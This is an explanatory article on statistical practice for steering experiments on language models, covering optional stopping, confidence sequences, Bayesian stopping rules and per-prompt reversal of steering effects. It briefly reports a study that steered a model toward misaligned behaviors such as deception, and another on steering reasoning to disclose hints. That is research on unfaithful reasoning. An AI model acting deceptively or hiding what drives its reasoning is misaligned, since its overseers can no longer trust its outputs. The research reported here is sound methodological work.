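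A/B testing platforms show results on a live dashboard, which makes it easy to check them before the experiment ends. In their 2018 paper on p-hacking, Berman and colleagues estimated that about 73% of experimenters stopped just when a positive effect reached 90% confidence. Stopping this way raised the false discovery rate among these experiments from 33% to 40%.

Johari, Pekelis and Walsh (2015), in *Always Valid Inference*, argued that users are right to want quick answers and that platforms should change the statistics rather than ask users to wait. They defined an always-valid p-value: if there is no effect, it has at most a 5% chance of being below 0.05 when the user stops, however the user decides when to stop.

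Their calculation uses a Bayes factor, *B*, which compares how probable the data are under two hypotheses. One is that the effect is zero, and the other is that it comes from a normal distribution around zero with standard deviation *V*. For *n* paired differences with standard deviation *σ*, let *r* = *nV*²/*σ*². Then

*B* = exp(*z*²*r* / (2(1 + *r*))) / √(1 + *r*)

where *z* is the usual test statistic. If there is no effect, *B* is an e-value, like the money of the gambler who started with $1, so the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. The always-valid p-value is 1 divided by the largest *B* so far. With 400 prompts and *V* = *σ*/10, *r* is 4. A *z* of 1.96, normally just significant, gives a *B* of 2.1 and, if *B* was never higher before, a p-value of 0.48. Getting down to 0.05 takes a *z* of about 3.1.

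The A/B testing company Optimizely launched a version of this method in January 2015. Johari and colleagues compared it with fixed-size tests on more than 40,000 past experiments. The always-valid test sometimes needed two to three times as many visitors as a fixed test whose designer had guessed the effect size exactly, but it typically finished much sooner when the guess was off by 30–50%. *Let Them Peek*, a 2026 paper from Meta by Perini, Garrard and colleagues, reports that experimenters still frequently monitor results and stop early.

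### How it happens in steering research

Adding prompts until the 95% confidence interval for the steering effect excludes zero makes a false positive more likely. A researcher who checks after every 100 prompts, up to 1,000, has a 19% chance of a false positive.

Researchers can also stop a feature search at the first success. If they test useless features one after another at the 5% level, they will find a significant one after 20 tests on average. An always-valid p-value calculated only for the last feature doesn't correct for the features they tested before it. They need to count every test, as procedures for online false discovery control do. *Continuous Monitoring of A/B Tests without Pain* (Deng, Lu and Chen, 2016) describes the same habit in product teams that modify and retest a change until it succeeds.

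Looking for failures can cause an error in the other direction. Suppose steering fails on 10 of 200 randomly chosen prompts, or 5%. Many of the failures involve computer code, so the researchers add 100 coding prompts, and steering fails on 30 of them. The pooled failure rate is 40/300, or 13%, which doesn't represent either the original population or coding prompts. Looking for failures is good practice, but researchers have to report the two sets of prompts separately or weight them.

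### Fixing the sample size or scheduling the looks

The simplest remedy is to choose the number of prompts in advance. To have an 80% chance of detecting an average effect of *m*, researchers need about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² *σ*² / *m*²

prompts, where *σ* is the standard deviation of the per-prompt effect. If *σ* is 50 points and *m* is 5, *n* is 784. They can read outputs along the way to catch bugs, as long as the size of the effect doesn't influence when they stop.

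Researchers who want the option of stopping early can plan a fixed number of looks and divide the 5% error probability among them. Ciolino, Kaizer and Bonner (2023), in *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials*, describe three common schedules. For five equally spaced looks, a trial can stop if the p-value is below these limits:

| Look | Pocock | Peto | O'Brien–Fleming |
|---|---|---|---|
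| 1 | 0.016 | 0.001 | 0.000005 |
| 2 | 0.016 | 0.001 | 0.0013 |
| 3 | 0.016 | 0.001 | 0.008 |
| 4 | 0.016 | 0.001 | 0.023 |
| 5 | 0.016 | 0.05 | 0.041 |

With five looks, the O'Brien–Fleming limit is a *z* of 2.04 × √(5/*k*) at look *k*, which falls to 2.04 at the last look. This makes early stopping very hard, but the final limit is only slightly stricter than the one for a single analysis. Pocock illustrates his own schedule with a lymphoma trial. At the fifth look, tumors had shrunk in 31 of 59 patients on one drug combination and 23 of 67 on the other. The p-value was about 0.04, which would have been significant in a trial with a single analysis but was above his limit of 0.016.

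With an alpha-spending function, researchers don't have to space their looks at the data equally. The function specifies how much of the 5% false positive rate they may have used by the time they have collected any given share of the planned data. Stopping because a feature seems to do nothing is safer. Ciolino and colleagues note that stopping only for lack of effect does not raise the false positive rate, though it can miss real effects.

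Perini and colleagues explain why companies rarely use scheduled looks on large platforms. The standard limits assume that each new batch of data is independent of the last, but the metrics are strongly correlated from day to day. Experiment owners also often wait to check guardrail metrics instead of stopping when the rule requires it. Both problems are easier to avoid in steering research, where researchers can randomize the prompt order beforehand and have a script apply the stopping rule.

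### Confidence sequences

Unlike a schedule, a confidence sequence doesn't require a maximum sample size. It gives an interval after every prompt, and with 95% probability all of these intervals contain the true value. The researcher can therefore stop at any time, for any reason, and report the current interval.

The simplest version uses Hoeffding's inequality, which applies to averages of independent scores between 0 and 1. For a sample size fixed in advance, the true average lies within

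√(ln(2/*δ*) / (2*n*))

of the observed one with probability of at least 1 − *δ*. At *n* = 2,000 and *δ* = 0.05, this radius is √(3.69 / 4,000) ≈ 0.030.

To allow a look after every score, the method gives each sample size its own small share of the error probability:

*δ*ₙ = 6*δ* / (*π*²*n*²)

These shares add up to *δ* because 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = *π*²/6. The chance that any interval misses is at most the sum of the separate chances, so it is at most 5%. At *n* = 2,000, *δ*ₙ is about 7.6 × 10⁻⁹, and the radius becomes

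√(ln(2 / (7.6 × 10⁻⁹)) / 4,000) = √(19.39 / 4,000) ≈ 0.070

Allowing for unlimited checks of the results makes the interval 2.3 times as wide. Getting the radius back to 0.030 would take about 12,500 scores. A paired steering effect can lie anywhere between −1 and 1, so its radius is twice as large. With 2,000 prompts it is 0.14, which is too large for most purposes.

### Betting against each candidate value

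A Hoeffding interval is wide because it depends only on the number of scores and their possible range. It is just as wide for scores that are all close to 0.97 as for scores that jump between 0 and 1. The betting version is narrower when the scores are consistent.

The gambler again starts with $1, but now bets that the true average is not some candidate value *m*. Each new score *Y* multiplies the money by

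1 + *λ*(*Y* − *m*)

A positive *λ* is a bet that the scores will average above *m*, and a negative *λ* is a bet that they will average below it. The gambler may use all earlier scores to choose *λ* but must choose it before seeing the next one. If *m* is the true average, the expected multiplier is 1 whatever *λ* is, so the game is fair and a researcher can reject *m* once the money reaches $20. The confidence sequence is the set of values of *m* not yet rejected.

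Suppose every score is 0.97, the candidate is 0.90 and *λ* is 0.5. Each score multiplies the money by 1.035, so the gambler has more than $20 after 88 scores. The Hoeffding sequence takes nearly 2,000 scores to exclude 0.90. Betting also works well for paired steering effects when steering changes few answers, because most of the differences are then zero.

The bets are fair only if the earlier scores don't help predict the error in the next one. Twenty answers to the same prompt break this condition. *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval*, a 2026 framework for testing whether models understand price charts, handles related items by averaging the scores in each independent block and basing the bet on that average. Steering researchers can likewise average the scores for each prompt's answers and place one bet per prompt.

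### Certified Interventional Fidelity

Asiaee applied both kinds of confidence sequence to interpretability in *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (July 2026). A researcher first states the estimand, whose outcome has to be a score between 0 and 1. Software updates the interval after each run. To certify that the average score is at least 0.90, the researcher keeps doing runs until the lower end of the interval reaches 0.90 or the budget runs out.

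The first experiment used a small network that recognizes handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. Asiaee compressed its second hidden layer from 512 units to 256 or fewer and tested whether the compressed network still behaved like the original. Each test replaced, in both networks, some units' values for one image with their values for another. Fidelity was the share of tests in which the two networks then predicted the same digit.

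When each unit had a 50% chance of replacement, no compressed network came close to a fidelity of 0.90. The best reached 0.69. With a 10% chance and 256 units, three of the four compression methods passed:

| Method | Estimated fidelity | Tests to certify 0.90, Hoeffding | Tests to certify 0.90, betting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping the units that vary most | 0.990 | 1,141 | 64 |
| Merging units | 0.984 | 1,219 | 93 |
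| Keeping random units | 0.954 | 3,549 | 249 |

A random choice of units also passed, so the certificate does not show that a compression method found anything special. The fourth method, hard pruning, stayed at a fidelity of about 0.10, which is what guessing among ten digits would give, even with 384 units. A random choice of that many units scored 0.988. A gap that large suggests a fault in the method or its code, which a confidence interval can't reveal.

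The second experiment tested circuits in GPT-2 small that complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Asiaee ran the model on a corrupted prompt but restored the original prompt's activations in 3 to 13 attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. The score was the share of the lost preference for "Mary" that this recovered, clipped to between 0 and 1.

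| Circuit | Average recovery | Runs to certify 0.90, betting | Runs to certify 0.90, Hoeffding | Runs to certify 0.95, betting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 heads | 0.964 | 110 | over 2,000 | 840 |
| 7 heads | 0.959 | 118 | over 2,000 | 1,545 |
| 9 heads | 0.970 | 104 | 1,973 | 413 |
| 11 heads | 0.971 | 104 | 1,954 | 369 |
| 13 heads | 0.972 | 102 | 1,875 | 357 |

These figures agree with the formulas. For the 13-head circuit, the Hoeffding radius has to shrink to 0.972 − 0.90 = 0.072, which takes about 1,875 runs. Betting the maximum that Asiaee allows, *λ* = 0.5, on scores of exactly 0.972 would take 85 runs. The actual strategy starts with no bet and raises it as evidence comes in, so 102 runs is plausible. Certifying 0.95 instead of 0.90 with Hoeffding would take about 25,000 runs.

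Because scores are cut off at 0, an intervention that moves the behavior the wrong way scores 0 instead of a negative number, and the average hides how much harm it did. Researchers who want to certify a steering effect should keep the negative values and rescale the range from −1 to 1.

### Searching for failures without biasing the average

Asiaee's framework also lets researchers concentrate on interventions that seem likely to fail. They draw each intervention from a mixture:

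*q* = (1 − *α*)*Π* + *α* × (any distribution they like)

The experimenter draws each intervention *i* from a mixture of two distributions. With probability 1 − *α* it comes from *Π*, the population of interventions the claim is about, and with probability *α* it comes from a second distribution that may change after every result. The experimenter then multiplies each score by *Π*(*i*)/*q*(*i*), the intervention's probability under *Π* divided by its probability under the mixture. This weight never exceeds 1/(1 − *α*), so no single run can dominate the estimate.

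Suppose *Π* gives ten layers equal probability, and steering fails half the time at one of them and never at the others. The true failure rate is 5%. Researchers who notice the bad layer and set *α* to 0.3 will draw it with probability 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.37, so their raw failure rate will be about 18.5%. Weighting each failure by 0.1/0.37 ≈ 0.27 brings the average back to 5%.

Asiaee's proof covers adaptive choice of interventions but still requires inputs to be drawn at random from their population. The same weights would work for prompts drawn from a fixed list with known probabilities, but not for prompts that someone writes by hand to break the steering, because those have no known probability.

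In Asiaee's tests, adaptive search, which learns from past failures, did not reduce the number of runs needed. Showing that one compressed network's fidelity was below 0.70 took a median of 88 runs with ordinary random sampling and 118 with adaptive search. Certifying another network, with a fidelity of about 0.92, took a median of 1,217 runs with random sampling and 3,800 with adaptive search. Each median comes from only five repetitions, but the results give no reason to expect adaptive search to be faster.

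Asiaee also checked how often the intervals contained the true value. In the harshest test, a script checked the interval after every 10 samples and stopped as soon as it excluded a chosen value. With betting, the lowest coverage was 0.930 for 90% intervals, 0.966 for 95% intervals and 0.992 for 99% intervals, all above their nominal levels. The paper's text reports a range of 0.930 to 1.000, but the 0.930 is for 90% intervals, while the main experiments used 95%. Each figure comes from 500 repetitions on one compressed network.

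### Is Bayesian analysis immune to stopping rules?

Some statisticians argue that Bayesian analysis makes these corrections unnecessary. A Bayesian starts with prior odds that an effect exists and multiplies them by the Bayes factor to get posterior odds. The posterior odds depend on the data collected, not on why the researcher stopped collecting data.

Deng and colleagues proved a version of this claim. If the posterior odds are *K* to 1 in favor of an effect when the experiment stops, the probability that there is no effect is 1/(*K* + 1). The proof assumes that the decision to stop uses only data already collected, that the calculation includes all of those data, and that both the prior odds and the distribution of effect sizes in the Bayes factor are correct.

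In their simulation, half of the experiments had a real effect, and the rule declared a finding at posterior odds of 9 to 1:

| Design | False positive rate | Power | False discovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look once, after 100 observations | 1.8% | 46.5% | 3.7% |
| Look after every observation, up to 100 | 6.0% | 59.9% | 9% |

Checking the results continuously tripled the false positive rate, but it also detected more real effects, and the false discovery rate stayed below the stated 10% limit. Bayesians and their critics can therefore both be right, because they are talking about different error rates.

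The condition on prior odds is hard to meet in steering research. If researchers assume even odds but only 1% of features have real effects, a Bayes factor of 9 gives true posterior odds of 9 × 1/99, or 1 to 11, so about 92% of such findings would be false. Companies can estimate the prior odds from past A/B tests. Schultzberg and Frånberg (2026), in *Bayesian Inference Procedures for A/B Testing*, say this takes about 200 experiments and warn that the estimate fails if the records contain only successful experiments. Published steering research probably has this flaw, since researchers seldom write papers about features that did nothing.

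The most common Bayesian shortcut offers no protection against false positives from peeking. Several commercial platforms treat every effect size as equally likely in advance and let users stop when the probability that B beats A passes 95%. Schultzberg and Frånberg show that this rule is identical to peeking at a one-sided p-value. In their simulation, it gave false positives in 30.3% of experiments with no effect, while stopping when the Bayes factor passed 20 gave them in less than 2%. The Bayes factor threshold limits false positives to 5% even if the prior is wrong, for the same reason that the gambler rarely reaches $20. Johari and colleagues' always-valid p-value uses the same Bayes factor, so in this case the Bayesian and non-Bayesian rules would stop the experiment at the same time.

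### Are prompts cheap enough to ignore the problem?

When a study steers one feature in a small model and measures a logit, the best plan is to fix a large sample in advance and run all of it. Running each prompt takes little compute, so the study doesn't need a stopping rule. The analysis is simple, and the confidence interval is narrower than a confidence sequence at the same sample size.

Costs rise quickly in larger studies. Steering 1,000 features on 500 prompts with 20 answers each produces 10 million answers, all of which a judge has to score. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) uses confidence sequences because running every question in a large benchmark is slow and expensive. Runs also end early for unplanned reasons, such as when the budget runs out or a provider withdraws the model.

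The ease of running more prompts also makes optional stopping more tempting. A researcher who gets a p-value of 0.07 from 10,000 prompts can run another 10,000 the same evening. Doing this once raises the false positive rate from 5% to 8%, and readers can't tell from the final dataset of 20,000 prompts that it happened. A fixed sample size protects readers only if the researcher registered it beforehand and kept to it.

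Researchers should schedule their looks at the data if they can set a maximum sample size in advance, and otherwise use a confidence sequence despite its lower detection rate. Schultzberg and Frånberg simulated experiments with up to 1,000 observations per group and a real effect of 0.2 standard deviations. A schedule of 14 looks detected the effect in 99.6% of experiments, compared with 94.1% for a Bayes factor and 95.5% for a confidence sequence. When they detected the effect, all three methods stopped after about 400 observations per group on average.

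## Effects that differ from prompt to prompt

An average steering effect can be beyond statistical doubt while steering backfires on every third prompt. Suppose the per-prompt effects *τ* follow a normal distribution with mean *θ* and standard deviation *σ*. The share of anti-steerable prompts, which move the wrong way, is then

share reversed = Φ(−*θ*/*σ*)

where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *z*. If a third of the prompts are reversed, *θ* is 0.43*σ*. On 500 prompts, the t-statistic for the average effect is then about

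*t* = (*θ*/*σ*) × √*n* = 0.43 × √500 ≈ 9.6

and anything above 1.96 counts as significant. Even with 46% of prompts reversed, *t* would typically be about 2.2. Adding prompts raises *t* further but leaves the reversed share where it was.

### How common reversals are

Statisticians call this variation heterogeneity. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) were the first to examine it prompt by prompt, in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*. They built difference-of-means vectors for 40 datasets of multiple-choice questions, most of them about a model's persona or about risks from advanced AI. They tested Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B on questions they had not used to build the vectors.

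For each question, they measured the logit of the answer that shows the behavior minus the logit of the other answer, at seven strengths *λ* from −1.5 to 1.5. Steerability is the slope of the straight line that best fits these seven differences *m*(*λ*). For these strengths, it works out as

steerability = Σ *λ* *m*(*λ*) / 7

A negative slope means that the question is anti-steerable. On several datasets, nearly half of the questions were.

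A share near one half can mean that steering does almost nothing, so the slopes scatter around zero, or that it has strong effects in opposite directions on different prompts. The average slope would be small in both cases. Tan and colleagues found signs of strong opposing effects in some datasets, such as one about preferring immediate rewards, where the slopes formed two separate clusters.

Some of the variation came from the answer format. Tan and colleagues balanced the data so that the answer showing the behavior was A as often as B, and "Yes" as often as "No". Steering still worked better toward one letter or word than the other. The preferred letter differed between datasets, while "Yes" was usually easier to steer toward than "No". Suppose a vector raises the answer that shows the behavior by 0.5 and also raises "Yes" by 1, each relative to the alternative. The effect is 1.5 where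 "Yes" shows the behavior and −0.5 where "No" does, so the average is 0.5 even though steering reduces the behavior on half of the prompts. Correcting for the model's ordinary preference for "Yes" wouldn't help, because that preference is there with and without steering and so cancels in the difference.

For some datasets, the letter and word biases explained much of the variance in steerability. For others, most of it remained unexplained.

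Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested whether better training prompts would help. They used Llama 2 7B and 36 of these multiple-choice datasets, with 250 training examples and 500 test questions per dataset. They built vectors from seven types of prompt, which differed in whether they included the answer, an instruction to show or avoid the behavior, and five worked examples. All seven types had a positive average effect, and none was clearly best. Steering moved the model the wrong way on about a third of all test questions, ranging from 3% to 50% depending on the dataset.

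Sampling noise can't explain these reversals, because the logits are exact. Noise in the vectors is also an unlikely explanation. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025), an extended version of the study, found that for most datasets, vectors from 150 examples had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with vectors from 500. But the count of reversals includes any fall in the logit difference, however small, so it doesn't mean that a third of the model's answers changed.

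### Predicting which behaviors steer reliably

Braun and colleagues found two properties of the training activations that predict how reliable a steering vector will be. Each training pair *i* gives a difference *Δ*ᵢ between the activations with and without the behavior, and the steering vector *v* is the average of these differences. One of the two properties is directional agreement, the average cosine similarity between each *Δ*ᵢ and *v*. Datasets with higher agreement had larger effects and fewer reversals.

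Braun also compared the lengths of these vectors. The average length of *Δ*ᵢ was about twice the length of *v* for the most steerable datasets and more than four times for the least steerable. This is nearly the same measurement, because the average component of the *Δ*ᵢ along *v* is exactly the length of *v*. If the *Δ*ᵢ have similar lengths, then

average cosine ≈ (length of *v*) / (average length of *Δ*ᵢ)

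or about 0.5 for the most steerable datasets and below 0.25 for the least. In the latter, the training pairs mostly point in different directions and largely cancel.

The other predictor is the separation between activations with and without the behavior, measured along *v*:

*d*′ = |difference between the two means| / √(average of the two variances)

With a small *d*′, the two groups overlap, and a push of fixed length takes some prompts too far and others not far enough.

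These measures rank behaviors but don't identify the prompts on which steering will have the opposite effect. Braun found that vectors from different prompt types tended to succeed on the same datasets, with correlations above 0.8 for many pairs of types. Across individual questions, the correlations were much weaker, and some were negative. One vector may therefore have the opposite effect on a question where another vector for the same behavior works as intended, so a list of anti-steerable prompts is only valid for the vector that produced it.

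A vector can also have the opposite of its intended effect overall, not just on some prompts. *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (2026) describes directions in the outputs of attention heads that align with text showing a concept but reliably suppress the concept when added. This problem shows up in the average effect, and reversing the vector's sign fixes it. Reversing the sign doesn't help when a vector fails on a third of prompts, because it would then fail on the other two thirds.

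The geometric predictors have less support outside multiple choice. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, steered Llama 3.1 8B toward 50 behaviors and had a judge score the generated text from 0 to 100. The separation between their positive and negative training examples correlated at −0.045 with the steered score. With 50 behaviors, the 95% interval runs from about −0.32 to 0.24, which rules out a strong relationship. This doesn't directly contradict Braun and colleagues, because Bas and Novak measured separation as a raw difference that ignores the spread within each group, and they compared it with the final score instead of the change from no steering.

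They also found large differences between kinds of behavior:

| Kind of behavior | Steering | Instruction in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misalignment, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Personas, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Bas and Novak suggest that steering can strengthen tendencies the model already has but can't supply the knowledge needed to imitate a particular person. The scores fit this idea, but they are weak evidence for it without unsteered scores for comparison, because a model that is agreeable and conscientious by default would score well on those traits without steering. The steered text was also less relevant, averaging 44.0 compared with about 80 for the prompted models. These scores are averages over many prompts, so they show how results vary between behaviors but not how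 often steering moved the behavior the wrong way on individual prompts.

### Newer models and generated text

Reversals also occur in models released after 2024. In *Where to Steer*, Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026) repeated the multiple-choice test on 13 of Tan and colleagues' datasets and included the larger and more recent Qwen3-32B. With a difference-of-means vector at the best single layer for each behavior, steering moved only 52% of questions in the intended direction, barely better than chance.

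Part of the problem was that every question was steered at the same layer. The best layer for an individual question was on average 3.8 layers away from the fixed one in Llama 2 and 6.5 layers away in Qwen 1.5. Gadgil and colleagues built a tiny network to show how the best layer can differ between inputs. Two of its four inputs need steering at layer 1 and the other two at layer 2, and steering any of them at the wrong layer makes the behavior worse.

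They then trained a small network to choose the layer from the text of the prompt. This raised the share of new questions that moved in the right direction from 52% to 78% in Qwen3-32B and from 75% to 85% in Llama 2. A perfect choice of layer would have raised average steerability by 55% in Llama 2 and 86% in Qwen 1.5, while the network raised it by about 19% and 12%. So some questions are anti-steerable only at a particular layer, but nobody can yet predict the right layer well.

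Gadgil and colleagues also report results for open-ended generation, but these results come from comparing the log-probabilities of two answers written in advance, so they don't show what the steered model would write.

Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, scored text that the models did generate. They gave models multiple-choice questions with a hint toward a wrong answer, such as a Stanford professor's supposed opinion. They then steered the models to mention the hint in their written reasoning. A judge decided whether each piece of reasoning mentioned it. For *n* questions, the average effect is

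(converted − regressed) / *n*

where converted questions gained a mention of the hint under steering and regressed questions lost one. In several settings, many conversions came with almost as many regressions. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that steering sometimes disturbs the reasoning without pushing it in any particular direction. A study that counted only conversions would have called this a success.

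The average effect depended on the model and the questions. It was near zero in Gemma 3 4B. In Gemma 3 12B, it was 26 percentage points on MMLU, 10 on reasoning puzzles and 6 on graduate-level science questions. Nguyen and colleagues used greedy decoding, so each result is repeatable, but a tiny change to the activations can still change the course of a long piece of reasoning. Steering along a matched random direction would also correct some answers and make others wrong. Researchers need that comparison to know how many reversals the feature itself causes.

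### What A/B testing teaches about subgroups

Companies that run A/B tests often want to know whether a change helps some customers and harms others. They can't observe the effect on any one customer, so they compare average effects between groups, such as new and returning customers. Three of their practices are useful in steering experiments.

Companies specify customer subgroups before a test because searching through them for significant effects creates the same multiple-testing problem as searching through features. Xie, Chen and Shi (2018) address this problem by controlling false discoveries in *False Discovery Rate Controlled Heterogeneous Treatment Effect Detection for Online Controlled Experiments*. Steering researchers face the same risk when they sort prompts by topic, length, language and tone.

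Careful analysts also test the difference between subgroups directly. Suppose steering raises refusal by 6 points on English prompts and by 3 points on French ones, each with a standard error of 2.5. Only the English effect is statistically significant, but the difference between the two is 3 points with a standard error of about 3.5, so there is no good evidence that the effect of steering depends on language.

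For larger comparisons, they use an interaction model:

*Y* = *a* + *bT* + *cG* + *dTG* + error

*T* is 1 for the treatment and 0 for the control, and *G* is 1 for members of the subgroup and 0 for everyone else. The coefficient *d* is the difference in effect between the subgroup and the rest. In a steering experiment, researchers can run each prompt both ways and subtract, which leaves

*τ* = *b* + *dG* + error

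The term *cG* cancels in the subtraction.

Detecting an interaction still takes a lot of data. If half of the prompts belong to the subgroup, the standard error of *d* is twice that of the average effect, so detecting a difference as large as the average effect takes four times as many prompts as detecting the average effect.

Steering researchers have two further advantages. They can plot the distribution of *τ* and see two clusters, or a long tail of reversed prompts, without guessing in advance which subgroup is responsible. They can also change the suspected cause, whereas an A/B tester can't make a returning customer new. For example, they can swap the letters A and B in a question, leave everything else alone, and check whether the reversal follows the letter, which would show that the letter caused it.

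Plotting the effects also makes subgroup hunting easier. Someone who reads 50 reversed prompts will nearly always notice something many of them share. Whatever they notice is a hypothesis to test on new prompts.

Whether an effect varies between prompts also depends on the scale used to measure it. If steering adds exactly 1 to the log-odds of refusal on every prompt, a 50% refusal rate rises by 23 percentage points to 73%, while a 95% rate rises by only 3 points to 98%. Some of the differences that Nguyen and colleagues found may come from the choice of scale. On MMLU, Gemma 3 12B already mentioned the hint in 62% of cases without steering, so no method could have raised that rate by more than 38 points. However, changing the scale can't turn a positive effect into a negative one, so it can't explain reversals.

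### Separating real variation from sampling noise

When researchers sample answers at random, some prompts will look anti-steerable by chance. Suppose steering raises the refusal rate from 45% to 55% on every prompt. With 20 answers per prompt with steering and 20 without, the measured effect on one prompt has a standard error of about 16 percentage points. Steering will then appear to reduce refusal on about 21% of prompts, although the true share is zero. With 100 answers per prompt in each condition, it will still appear to do so on about 7%.

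A variance decomposition removes this noise:

variance of measured effects = variance of true effects + average sampling variance

Researchers can calculate the left side from the measured effects. For a prompt with *k* answers in each condition and refusal rates of *p*₁ and *p*₀, the sampling variance is about

[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₀(1 − *p*₀)] / *k*

If *k* is small, dividing by *k* − 1 corrects for having estimated the rates from the same answers.

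Suppose the measured effects average 10 points across prompts, with a standard deviation of 20. If each prompt has 20 answers with steering and 20 without, and refusal rates are near 50%, the sampling variance is about 250 squared points. The true variance is then 400 − 250 = 150, so the true standard deviation is about 12 points. If the true effects are roughly normal, steering has the reverse effect on Φ(−10/12), or about 20%, of prompts. The uncorrected standard deviation would give 31%.

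The assumption that effects are normally distributed can fail badly, because a distribution with two clusters can have the same mean and variance as one with a single peak. Researchers can check for real reversals without this assumption by sampling a second set of answers to the prompts that looked reversed. If noise produced the apparent reversals, the new effects will average close to the effect on the other prompts. If they average below zero, some of the reversals are real. The check has to use only the new answers, since the researchers chose these prompts for their low scores in the first set.

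One steered and one unsteered answer per prompt give an unbiased estimate of the average effect but very little information about how much the effect varies from prompt to prompt. Extra answers per prompt are therefore more useful for studying this variation than for estimating the average.

### From the tested prompts to new ones

Researchers who test 500 prompts usually want to support a claim about prompts that nobody has tried, so they have to treat the 500 as a sample from a population. If they wrote all 500 from a few templates, they have sampled only those few from the population of templates.

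A random-effects model describes this situation. For prompt *i* from template *j*,

*τ*ⱼᵢ = *θ* + *u*ⱼ + *e*ⱼᵢ

where *θ* is the average over all templates, *u*ⱼ is how far template *j* departs from that average, and *e*ⱼᵢ is the remaining variation between prompts from the same template. With *J* templates and *m* prompts from each, the variance of the estimated average is

Var(*u*)/*J* + Var(*e*)/(*Jm*)

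More prompts per template shrink only the second term.

Suppose researchers write 20 prompts from each of five templates, and the average effects for the templates are 22, 15, 9, 4 and −5 points. The overall average is 9. If effects within a template have a standard deviation of 20 points, three different 95% intervals are possible:

| What the interval is for | 95% interval, in points |
|---|---|
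| Average effect, treating all 100 prompts as independent | 4.7 to 13.3 |
| Average effect over all templates of this kind | −3.8 to 21.8 |
| Average effect on 20 prompts from one new template | −22 to 40 |

The last two intervals use the standard deviation of the five template averages, *s* = 10.3, and the critical value for five observations, 2.78. The interval for the overall average extends 2.78 × *s*/√5 to either side. The interval for a new template extends 2.78 × *s* × √(1 + 1/5), because the effect on a new template will also differ from the overall average. Someone who plans to use the feature in one new setting needs the widest of the three intervals, but papers usually report the narrowest.

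If steering works on all five templates tested, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate among templates of that kind is still 1 − 0.05^(1/5), or about 45%. If it works on 20 out of 20, the limit is about 14%. Testing 20 templates with five prompts each therefore supports a much stronger claim than testing five templates with 20 prompts each, and it takes the same amount of computation.

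Statistical formulas can't generalize a result to a population that the researchers didn't sample. Tan and colleagues therefore also tested their vectors after adding instructions for or against the behavior to the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation) or to the user's message. The vectors mostly continued to work well for behaviors they had steered well with the original prompts. The rank correlation between steerability before and after the change was 0.89 for Llama 2 and 0.69 for Qwen 1.5. Steering was less effective on average after the change, particularly in Qwen.

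Gadgil and colleagues used the same kinds of instructions and reported the share of questions that a fixed-layer vector moved the right way:

| Added instruction | Llama 2 7B | Qwen 1.5 14B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 83% |
| System prompt, for the behavior | 75% | 78% |
| System prompt, against the behavior | 74% | 69% |
| User's message, for the behavior | 75% | 77% |
| User's message, against the behavior | 70% | 69% |

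In Qwen, an instruction against the behavior raised the reversed share from 17% to 31%. Tan and colleagues found a related but weak pattern in which vectors transferred better between two kinds of prompt if the unsteered model behaved similarly on both. This is a drawback because people mostly want to steer a model toward things it wouldn't otherwise do.

Steering vectors have had mixed results when applied to a new topic or task. *How Far Can You Steer?* built sycophancy vectors from questions about language technology research and tested them on political questions, and vice versa. The effect had the intended sign in 14 of 16 cases. Among the nine cases with a clear effect on the original topic, the median vector kept 46.5% of that effect on the new one. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) tested 36 vectors on summarizing and writing emails, and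 found significant drops compared with prompts designed to bring out a style.

Prompt format also matters. In *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026), function vectors worked best when they came from the same kind of prompt as the test. They often lost much of their effect when they came from French or multiple-choice prompts instead. The paper's alternative, concept vectors, had smaller effects on the original format but kept more of their effect across formats.

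Other results are more encouraging. Yang and colleagues compared 23 methods and found that steering often kept its effect on the target when the prompts changed, even to another language. Nguyen and colleagues found that a vector built from one dataset worked about as well on a second dataset as a vector built from that second dataset. In Gemma 3 12B, the size of the effect depended mostly on the questions being answered and hardly at all on the source of the vector. A vector can therefore transfer well to a setting where no vector has much effect. To distinguish this from a failure to transfer, researchers have to build a second vector from the new setting and compare the two.

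### What to report

A steering paper should show the distribution of per-prompt effects, preferably as a histogram next to one for matched random directions. For small pushes, a random direction moves the average prompt the wrong way half the time. Steering that moves 33% of prompts the wrong way does better than that, but 33% is closer to half than most readers would guess from a t-statistic of 9.6.

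Researchers should report a confidence interval for the share of prompts on which steering has the opposite of the intended effect. If this happens on 167 of 500 independently drawn prompts, the share is 33%, with an interval from about 29% to 38%. Researchers should also state the smallest change that matters, *m*. They can then report the shares of prompts on which the outcome moved by at least *m* in the intended direction, by at least *m* in the opposite direction, and by less than *m* in either direction. This way, negligible logit changes don't count as successes or failures. For sampled text, researchers should estimate these shares from repeated answers to each prompt, after removing the sampling noise.

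Finally, the paper should report the effect in the worst of the subgroups that the researchers named in advance, and how many subgroups they examined. The lowest of several noisy estimates tends to understate the true effect, which is the winner's curse in reverse. Running new prompts from that subgroup shows how much of the shortfall is real.

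## When one intervention changes the effect of another

A feature's effect can depend on what else the researchers change in the model, as well as on the prompt. A/B testers call this interference when two tests running at the same time change each other's results. They also use the word when one user's treatment affects another user's outcome, as when both groups in a ride-hailing test compete for the same drivers.

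### Interference in A/B tests

Companies deal with interference between users by randomizing larger units. In cluster randomization, everyone in a city gets the same version, because drivers in one city don't serve passengers in another. If there are too few cities, companies can alternate periods instead, giving a whole city version A for an hour and version B for the next. Both designs reduce bias but make estimates less precise, because they leave fewer independent units. For example, a test that randomizes 40 cities has 40 independent units, even if it includes 5 million users.

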